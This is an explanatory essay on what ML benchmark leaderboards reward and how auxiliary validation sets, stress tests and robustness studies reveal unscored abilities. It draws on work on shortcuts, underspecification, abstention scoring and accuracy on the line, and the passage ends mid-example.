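# What benchmark leaderboards reward, and how auxiliary validation sets test the rest

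## Benchmarks, leaderboards and validation sets

A benchmark is a shared test for machine-learning models, made up of a task, a set of examples with known right answers, and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. Researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the 2010s, and later tested language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes the method as splitting the data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with one part, and ranking their models on the other.

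The main score is the single number used to rank the models. On a benchmark with one task, it is often accuracy, the share of right answers. On a benchmark with many tasks, it is usually an average over them, and a top average is a weaker result than it looks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten benchmarks with public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three fairly lenient checks: its lead had to be more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, and reversing the order had to require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

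*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) defines a leaderboard as any ranking of models by their performance on a shared benchmark, and assumes only that every model is tested on the same held-out data. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, fits this definition only loosely. Visitors type a prompt, receive two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce the main score, and there is no answer key.

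### Training, validation and test data

Developers split their labelled data because a model's performance on examples it has already learned from is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes the usual three-way split. The developer trains several versions of a model on the training set, each with different settings, and picks the one that scores best on the validation set. The developer then runs only that version on the test set, to get a final estimate of how it will do on new data. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam, and tuning on the test set to knowing the exam answers in advance.

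A third set is needed because luck affects which version scores highest on the validation set. If a developer tries fifty versions of about equal quality, the highest-scoring one will probably be one that happens to suit the validation examples, so its score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) classifies data by how it is used. Any score that helps to choose a model is a selection criterion, and only data that played no role in development should be called "test" data. By this standard, a file named "test" that a developer has consulted every week for a year is a validation set.

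Public benchmarks are hard to reconcile with that rule. Hardt recalls that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had advised locking them in a vault. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that even when the test answers stay private, a developer can resubmit repeatedly and adjust the model to the scores. How much harm this does is disputed. Hardt defends benchmarks on the grounds that the ranking of models has carried over well from one image dataset to another, although their accuracies have not. He does not extend this defense to benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

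### How a leaderboard rewards an ability

A leaderboard rewards an ability through people's decisions. Developers keep some versions of a model, reviewers accept some papers, companies release some products, and customers adopt some of those. If the main score influences these decisions, the models selected will be strong in whatever raises it.

The best documented of these decisions is the developer's. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of 27 noisy scores raises the published figure even if the versions are equally good, just as a validation score overstates the quality of the model it was used to select. The researchers also found that raising Arena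 data's share of a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test set of Arena-like prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain that may not extend to other prompts. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and so has a stake in the complaint.

For papers the evidence is more indirect. Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large conferences for the phrase "state of the art" (the best result so far) and its variants. In 2025 the share that used it ranged from about 20% at ACL, a language-processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. CVPR's share had been 53% in 2021. Because Oh counted only accepted papers, these figures show how common the claim is, but not whether it helps a paper get accepted. The advice given to reviewers is better evidence of their habits. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for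 ACL and its sister conferences, lists bad reasons for criticising a paper, including that its results do not beat the state of the art. This official warning suggests that reviewers do make that criticism, but it doesn't show how often the criticism decides whether a paper is accepted.

The evidence for how leaderboards affect model release and adoption is mostly testimony from people in the field. Hardt mentions chief executives who recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders, and Singh and colleagues say the Arena has enormous influence on the press, the industry and academic research. Neither measured how many customers choose a model by its rank.

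### What the ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky gave an early account of what this selection misses. They borrow the notion of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treat both the leaderboard and the user as consumers of models. The leaderboard's utility depends only on the model's rank. A user's utility depends on the model's accuracy, size, speed and energy use, its fairness to different groups, and how well it handles unusual or hostile inputs. An improvement in any of these can increase the user's utility, but it increases the leaderboard's utility only if it also raises the model's rank.

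They illustrate the gap with invented but plausible numbers: two simple models reach 78% and 81% on some task, and a very large one reaches 92%. A light model at about 85% would suit many users, but the leaderboard gives nobody much reason to build it. The two authors concede that people do build such models because users want them, so the incentive comes from outside the leaderboard.

The argument is about incentives and does not imply that leaderboard winners are fragile. An ability that nobody scores may still tend to rise with the main score, and the leaderboard then rewards it through correlation. Whether this happens has to be measured for each ability, and the measurements conflict.

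### Shortcuts and robustness

If a classifier's training photographs nearly always show cows on grass, detecting grass works almost as well on those photographs as detecting cows. A classifier that has learned to detect grass will also score well on in-distribution test photographs, which come from the same source as the training data. It will fail on a collection of photographs of cows on beaches. That collection is out-of-distribution because it comes from a source that differs from the training data in a stated way, here the background.

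Grass is a shortcut in this example, a feature that predicts the label in the benchmark's data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses the other common name, spurious correlation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that if all the test data are in-distribution, no score can distinguish a model that uses a shortcut from one that has learned what its makers intended. Underspecification means that many models reach the same main score but behave differently elsewhere.

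The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-recognition service on three photographs. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow in an unusual setting, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are enough to show that this failure can happen, but too few to estimate how often it does.

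Robustness means keeping performance under a stated kind of change in the input or setting. A cow classifier may be robust to dim light but not to a new background, so no one can check a claim that it is "robust" unless the claim specifies the kind of change.

### Context-sensitive behaviour

The background should never change the answer in the cow example, but in many tasks the context sometimes should. Context-sensitive behaviour means both changing the answer when relevant context changes and keeping it when only irrelevant context changes.

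A model that answers questions about short passages might be given "The café opens at nine. The museum opens at ten." and asked when the museum opens. The right answer is ten. Deleting the second sentence is a relevant change, and the model should then reply that the answer isn't in the passage. Adding a third sentence to the original passage, such as "The gift shop sells postcards," is an irrelevant change, and the answer should still be ten.

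One model learned the museum's hours in training and answers "ten" whatever the passage says. It passes when a sentence about the gift shop is added but fails when the sentence about the museum is deleted. Another model uses only the last sentence of a passage, and if the answer isn't there, it replies that the passage does not say. It passes when the museum sentence is deleted and would also pass if "ten" were changed to "eleven", but it fails when the gift shop sentence is added, because the museum sentence is no longer last. Both models answer correctly on the original passage, so a main score built from similar passages would rank them equally.

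SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, is a real counterpart to the deletion case. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that it was created because existing systems could not reliably decline a question that had no answer in the text. But unanswerable questions alone would not reveal the flaw in the second model, which declines too readily, so a check on context-sensitive behaviour needs both kinds of change.

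### The auxiliary validation set

An auxiliary validation set is a second labelled set, kept out of training, that measures an ability the main score leaves out and helps people compare or choose models. For the question-answering task, it could be a few hundred edited passages, some with relevant changes and some with irrelevant ones, each paired with the correct answer.

Beery and colleagues built an early auxiliary validation set, although they did not call it that. They used photographs from 20 camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and wanted classifiers that would work at locations absent from training. They kept one validation set from the ten locations used in training and another from a single new location. In each experiment they saved two models, one they expected to do best at familiar locations and one they expected to do best at new ones. In one experiment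 the error rate was 19% at familiar locations and 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double.

The design's weak point is that it includes only one new location. Baygin and colleagues insist on counting whatever will be new when the model is used. If the claim is about new people, 600 snippets of brain recording from 30 people count as 30 cases. By the same rule, the 1,725 validation images from the new location count as one case.

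An ordinary validation set usually comes from the same source as the training data and measures the main score or something close to it. Selecting models with it therefore tends to favor the same ones as the leaderboard, including those that rely on shortcuts. An auxiliary validation set is meant to reveal differences between models that the main score misses. The full argument for using one to choose a model depends on underspecification.

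Unlike a test set, an auxiliary validation set is used to choose a model. If someone picks a model because it did best on the edited passages, its score on them overstates how well it handles such passages, and an unbiased estimate needs fresh passages of the same kind. Beery and colleagues held back nine more new locations as test data for this purpose.

The boundary between an auxiliary validation set and a second leaderboard is less firm. StereoSet, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, publicly ranks language models by how unbiased they are, which most leaderboards ignore. Developers can tune towards it as they do towards any other leaderboard. The maker of an auxiliary validation set can keep it private and consider its result alongside the main score when making a particular decision. The two might contain identical examples, but a validation set published with a ranking becomes a second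 leaderboard, subject to the same pressures.

NIST, the United States' standards agency, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on draft guidance (open until 31 March 2026). Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard therefore has little settled procedure for checking whether the top model has the ability they need, which the ranking cannot show.

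## Working out which abilities a score rewards

Someone choosing a model can start by listing the abilities they need and working out how each one relates to the main score. An ability is scored if improving it, with everything else unchanged, raises the main score. It is penalised if improving it alone lowers the score. It is rewarded through correlation if improving it alone does not change the score, but models with higher scores tend to have more of it. Otherwise, the score neither rewards nor penalises it.

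Suppose a benchmark consists of short passages with questions, and every answer is in the passage. The benchmark scores how well a model finds answers, but not whether it notices that a passage has no answer, since no item tests this. It may still reward that ability through correlation, if models that are good at finding answers are usually good at noticing missing ones too. It penalises caution, because declining to answer in doubtful cases is always wrong when every question has an answer.

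Two tests help show which abilities a score rewards. The fixed-score test measures how much an ability varies among models with nearly the same main score. The changed-ability test shows whether the main score moves when researchers alter the ability and leave the rest of the model alone as far as possible.

| How the score treats the ability | Fixed-score test | Changed-ability test (improving the ability) |
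|---|---|---|
| Scored | Ability varies little, unless few items depend on it | Score rises |
| Rewarded through correlation | Ability varies less than it does among models with different scores | Score stays the same |
| Not rewarded | Ability varies as much as it does among models in general | Score stays the same |
| Penalised | Ability can vary widely, with other abilities making up the difference | Score falls |

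### Holding the score fixed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace underspecification to the training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model. They distinguish it from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favour a shortcut. For instance, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped to predict the labels, so any classifier that made the best use of the data would have relied on it. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a model without such a flaw can score as well as a model with it, and which one the developer gets depends on accidents of training.

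Their simplest example comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.3 with D = 10. Both pairs of values fit the early counts, but with the first, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 30%. In the researchers' simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

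For larger models, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same pipeline many times with different random seeds, which determine the random parts of training, such as some of the starting weights. They then gave every copy a stress test, an evaluation of behaviour that the main score doesn't measure. They describe three kinds: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test splits ordinary test data into subgroups and compares accuracy across them. The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more on some skin types than it did overall. Accuracy varies more in small subgroups by chance alone, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much the copies' accuracy varied within these random groups. The real variation was larger than shuffling usually produced for one skin type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but not for the three others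 they reported. The researchers call the result exploratory. If four such tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.03 by chance about one time in nine.

A shifted test uses out-of-distribution data. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet at best weakly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated photographs.

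Of the three, a contrastive test comes closest to checking context-sensitive behaviour, because it compares a system's outputs on matched versions of one item. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 copies of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, based on Google's 2018 language model BERT. The copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard benchmark. They then changed the pronoun's gender in sentences that mention an occupation, where other cues settle the answer. The effect of this change correlated with the real share of women in each occupation more strongly in some copies (0.51) than in others (0.26).

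A score can reward an ability even when models with the same score vary widely in that ability. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 30 copies of a much larger image classifier, which had first learned from a separate collection of about 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, far above ResNet-50 on both, even though the ImageNet score predicted little about accuracy on pixelated images among copies of the same pipeline. The two pipelines differ in size, training data and much else, so testing whether this is a general pattern takes many models with a range of scores. Researchers use this approach to look for accuracy on the line, the pattern in which out-of-distribution accuracy rises in step with in-distribution accuracy.

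The spread can be far wider than this. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, meaning they trained each copy further on that particular task. MNLI is a benchmark of sentence pairs, and for each pair the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. Their MNLI accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%.

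The researchers then ran every copy on HANS, a test set for catching models that rely on rules of thumb about sentence structure. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule is right that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", but wrong that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where the rule fails, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these, where the subject and object are swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copies made the distinction unreliably.

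Some of the variation between copies in any such experiment is due to chance in the choice of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain without the chance effects of that particular test set. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

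The HANS spread is far too wide to be explained by chance in the choice of test items. Even with only 100 items, that chance would give accuracy a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The copies also seem to fall into distinct kinds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the error surface that a model descends during training. They found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs lay in separate basins of that surface from those that failed.

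BERT is several generations old, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. The experiment still shows how to run the fixed-score test, which requires several models with nearly equal scores, a second test on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a check that the differences are larger than chance variation in sampling would explain.

### Changing the ability

The copies of BERT came to differ by accident, but Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, set out to make English-to-Russian translations of film subtitles fit together better across sentences. Standard systems at the time translated one sentence at a time. The researchers had people judge 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences from such a system, and in 7% of the pairs both translations were fine separately but did not fit together. A character might address the same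 person formally in one sentence and informally in the next. "Julia" became "Dzhuliya" in one sentence and "Yuliya" in the next. After "you saw what happened", the system translated "We all did" as "We all wanted", because Russian needs a full verb there and the system had no access to the previous sentence, which contained the right one.

The usual main score in translation is BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Voita and colleagues built four test sets to measure consistency separately. Each item has a correct translation and one or more altered versions that are acceptable sentence by sentence but wrong in context. A system passes if it gives the correct translation the best score. They then built a system that translates each sentence alone, then uses up to three neighbouring sentences to revise the result. They compared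 it with the sentence-by-sentence system and with a simpler one that joins neighbouring sentences into one input.

| System | BLEU | Formal or informal "you" (%) | Names (%) | Word endings after an omission (%) | Omitted verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 32.40 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 53.0 | 28.4 |
| Second pass with context | 32.38 | 81.6 | 58.1 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| Joined sentences | 31.56 | 83.5 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |

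The second pass raised consistency by 12 to 52 points and left BLEU essentially unchanged. A BLEU leaderboard would rank the joined-sentence system last, although it did best on two of the four consistency sets. Voita and colleagues attribute the system's lower BLEU to its training, which mixed text with and without context, so the ranking doesn't mean that BLEU penalises consistency.

BLEU is insensitive to consistency because it counts matches with the reference. Suppose a name has two accepted Russian forms and occurs twice, and the reference uses one form both times. A system that picks a form at random and sticks to it matches the reference either twice or not at all, averaging one match. An inconsistent system uses each form once and always gets exactly one match. Consistency therefore adds no matches on average for any system, old or new, wherever the reference contains only one of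 several acceptable wordings. The consistency percentages, however, date from 2019 and do not show how well current systems handle context.

The comparison has a weakness as a changed-ability test, because the second pass is a whole extra network whose positive and negative effects on BLEU could have cancelled out. A narrower experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers varied how often, during training, they gave the second pass a deliberately corrupted reference translation as its first draft. Across four settings, BLEU stayed between 32.31 and 32.45, while accuracy on names rose from 48.7% to 65.0% and accuracy on formal and informal "you" fell from 84.1% to 80.0%. These two abilities are better listed separately, since a single entry for "uses context" would have hidden that one improved while the other got worse.

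The paper also reports that BLEU, the main score, levelled off after about 40,000 batches of training examples, while accuracy on names kept rising. A developer who relied on BLEU alone to decide when to stop training would have kept a less consistent system.

### Abilities the score penalises

Admitting ignorance is an ability that right-or-wrong marking clearly penalises. A correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. More generally, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response to this marking, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

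Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 300. The other guesses and gets 60 of them right. The guesser scores 76% and the abstainer 70%, so the guesser ranks higher, although it gave 240 wrong answers and the abstainer gave none.

The penalty for abstaining depends on how easy the answers are to guess. On questions with four answer options, a blind guess is right one time in four, so a model that abstains on 30% of them scores 7.5 points lower than it would by guessing. If the questions ask for people's birthdays, the difference is less than a tenth of a point.

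Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. Abstaining still earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right now earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper has 2, apparently a slip) and 9 for 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, the guesser in the example scores 760 − 3 × 240 = 40 points, and the abstainer still scores 700.

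Because the threshold is part of the prompt, this marking also tests whether a model adapts its answers to context. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 0.5 and say "I don't know" when the threshold is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

They also looked at the marking rules of ten well-known benchmarks. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

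Right-or-wrong marking penalises abstention as a matter of arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues also argue that this penalty explains why models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. They base this claim on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment that trained models with and without the penalty. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in what gets blamed for the problem.

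"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that extra tests for made-up answers are unlikely to change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks should change their scoring instead. This is a reasonable worry about what developers will build. But choosing between finished models is a narrower problem, and a separate measure of abstention can help with it whatever the leaderboards do.

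### How averaging divides the reward

A benchmark can test an ability that has little effect on its main score. When the main score is overall accuracy, it is the average of the subject areas' accuracies, weighted by each area's share of the items. If an area holds 5% of the items, a 10-point improvement in it raises the main score by half a point. The same improvement in an area with 60% of the items raises it by 6 points, twelve times as much. A developer who wants a higher rank therefore has more reason to work on the larger area, whatever users need.

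Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, devised a measure called HARMONY to indicate how well an average represents a model's performance across the areas of a benchmark. Each area gets a weight:

weight = share of items × exp(−((a − m)/b)²)

Here a is the model's accuracy in the area, m is its overall accuracy, and b is a scale based on how far apart the area accuracies typically lie. The second factor is 1 for an area at the average and shrinks towards 0 for areas far above or below it. The researchers rescale the weights to add up to 1, compute their entropy (a standard measure of evenness), and divide by the largest possible entropy. HARMONY is close to 0 when one area has nearly all the weight, and 1 when all areas have equal weight.

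In the main analysis, each area is a cluster of questions for which the model produces similar probabilities over possible outputs. The areas can therefore differ between models, even on the same benchmark, and they don't have to match the benchmark's own headings.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families, and found that HARMONY varied substantially between benchmarks. They then pruned each benchmark by removing questions that closely resembled others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount. A PubMedQA score therefore depends partly on how many similar questions of each kind the benchmark contains. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers removed up to half the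 questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as few as 5% from those with high HARMONY, though they report a check on the pruning rate.

HARMONY depends on both how evenly a benchmark's items are spread across areas and how evenly a model performs across them. Suppose a benchmark has three areas with 80%, 10% and 10% of the items, and a model gets 82% in each. The average matches the model's accuracy in every area, yet HARMONY is only 0.58 because the shares are uneven. A low value is a reason to look at each area's share and accuracy, which show how much the area can contribute to the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend using HARMONY alongside such a breakdown.

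As two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, were trained, HARMONY, which measures how evenly performance is spread across areas, dipped early and then rose steadily, while average accuracy changed only slightly. This resembles a fixed-score test on a single model over time. Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

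To find out which abilities a benchmark rewards, one has to read a sample of its items, read the marking rule and count how many items depend on the ability in question. The benchmark's name can mislead. MNLI stands for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can tell what a sentence implies. Among McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, all of which scored about 84%, at least one failed every item in which subject and object trade places. The "SWE" in SWE-bench refers to software engineering, but the score measures only whether a repair passes a set of automatic tests, with no credit for writing clear code or asking the user what they meant.

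Which abilities a score rewards depends on the marking rule as much as on the items. Right-or-wrong marking penalises "I don't know", but the same items marked under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward that answer when the model is unsure. If a leaderboard changes its marking rule, the abilities it rewards have to be worked out again.

Neither test works with a poor measure of the ability. Counting repeated words, for example, is a poor measure of consistency in translation, even though a consistent translator reuses the same terms. Voita and colleagues found that their sentence-by-sentence system repeated words more than the human reference did, so it would have scored higher on this count despite being inconsistent about names.

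Averaging scores across different kinds of examples can hide a large difference even when the measure is sound. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the right answer, all 100 copies of BERT scored between 93% and 98%. A model that always answers "implies" gets all of those pairs right and misses all the pairs where the rule fails, so with equal numbers of each it averages 50%, the same as random guessing. Averaging the two kinds would also have roughly halved the 50-point spread between the copies on the pairs where the rule fails.

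A result for one model may not hold after the model is retrained. McCoy and colleagues changed only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples, and accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% while the MNLI score varied by about a point. If a developer retrains a model and reports the same main score, the buyer has to measure the unscored abilities again.

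## Checking whether higher scores bring robustness in image classifiers

If models' unscored abilities rose dependably with their main scores, a buyer could skip much of the expensive work of measuring them. Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers to see whether this holds for one ability, robustness to changes in the images. Studies up to 2021 mostly found that classifiers with higher scores were also more robust. Later studies found exceptions, and some argue that the usual test sets cannot reveal when a classifier relies on shortcuts.

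### How the check works

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) train many models on data from one source, varying the model type, settings and amount of training data. They measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source (standard accuracy) and on data from a different source (shifted accuracy). They then plot shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, with one point per model. If the points lie close to a rising line, the pair of datasets shows accuracy on the line.

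Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the points tend to curve near the top of an ordinary plot. Stretching both axes straightens them. The logit scale does this by replacing an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The probit scale, which Miller and colleagues use, replaces p with the value that has a share p of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. The two scales give similar pictures.

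Suppose the line for some shift is

logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(standard accuracy) − 0.7

A model with a standard accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.686, which converts back to 66.5%. In terms of odds, this shift roughly halves a model's odds of being right, from 4 to 1 down to about 2 to 1. If the model actually reaches 72% on the shifted images, it does 5.5 points better than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), named this difference effective robustness:

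effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

The curve β maps a model's accuracy on the standard test set to its predicted accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues fitted it to models that had no special training for robustness.

The drop in accuracy alone is a poor substitute for comparing a model with the line above. On that line, a model with 80% standard accuracy should lose 13.5 points, and one with 90% should lose only 8.3. Judged by the drop, the second model would seem more robust, although both do exactly as well as their standard accuracy predicts.

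Effective robustness can also mislead when used alone. Suppose a developer starts with the model that has 80% standard accuracy and 66.5% shifted accuracy, and tries a training method meant to make it more robust. Standard accuracy falls to 70% and shifted accuracy to 60%. The line predicts 53.7% shifted accuracy for a model with 70% standard accuracy, so effective robustness has risen from zero to 6.3 points, even though the model now gets fewer shifted images right. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −6.5 points here. Few of the 204 models they tested gained on both measures, and none gained a lot on both.

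### The evidence from the ImageNet years

The studies that made the case for benchmarks date from 2019 to 2021 and used the classifiers of that time. They are now out of date as a guide to particular models, but their method and argument are still in use.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) provided early evidence by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. According to Miller and colleagues, such reconstructions followed the original procedures closely, but small differences changed the models' accuracies substantially. Even so, a model's accuracy on the old images predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly.

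Miller and colleagues then looked for the same pattern under other kinds of shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar ones in the training set. The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

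| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
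| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

With an R² of 0.99 or more over a wide range of accuracies, the order of the models barely changes under the shift, except among models with similar accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions, training for longer, using more data or changing the settings moved models only along the line. This is good evidence that, in these cases, ranking models by standard accuracy also rewarded robustness to the shift, because the two were correlated. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising standard accuracy is the only way, or even the best way, to raise shifted accuracy.

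The pattern does not hold for every shift. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour. Among models with a standard accuracy of 95%, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images to add variety, only reduced it. On CIFAR-10, plotting accuracy under artificial fog against standard accuracy gave a nearly perfect line, but plotting accuracy under one common kind of random noise did not. Anyone claiming that higher scores bring robustness therefore has to specify the shift, as with any claim of robustness.

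### Weaker gains and inverse relationships

Robustness may improve only slowly as benchmark scores rise. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards and colleagues used two large collections of photographs contributed by people around the world. They found that advances on ImageNet brought 2.5 times as much progress on the standard robustness benchmarks as on these photographs. The best models of the time also had nearly three times the disparity between regions.

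Those results are compatible with a rising line. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in one region and from 50% to 60% in another, with equal numbers of photographs from each. The average rises from 55% to 70%, but the gap between the regions doubles. People who need a classifier for the second region benefit from the better model, but only half as much as people in the first.

A falling line is a more serious problem, because the leaderboard then ranks less robust models higher. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such cases in several real datasets. The best shifted accuracy required a lower standard accuracy, and raising standard accuracy improved shifted accuracy less and less, then reduced it.

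Teney and colleagues also explain how earlier studies might have missed this. Researchers commonly keep only the version of a model with the highest standard accuracy, so they discard versions that score slightly lower on standard data but much better on shifted data. The plotted results can then show both accuracies rising together, even though better models for the shifted data existed. This is a strong objection to conclusions drawn from selected models. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10, which include partly trained networks and many different settings. Finding inverse relationships in several datasets also does not show how common they are.

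### What a shifted test set has to contain

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on a test set from a new place if the shortcut also works there. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study in which researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on these patients but may miss untreated collapsed lungs, where diagnosis matters most.

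The developer might then test the model on X-rays from another hospital. If doctors there also insert tubes before many of the X-rays, the tube still predicts the diagnosis, and a model that relies on it will still score well. The test data are out-of-distribution because the hospital, machines and patients are all new, but they don't expose the shortcut because the link between tube and diagnosis hasn't changed.

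Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard robustness benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that their shifted data do not include a change in shortcuts that harms the models relying on them. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, three of the same researchers state that a benchmark is suitable if, in the shifted data, the link between shortcut and label reverses or the shortcut's signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

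A simplified version of the X-ray case shows how weak is weak enough. Let y be +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one, with equal numbers of each. A model can use two clues:

lung clue = y + noise with variance 1

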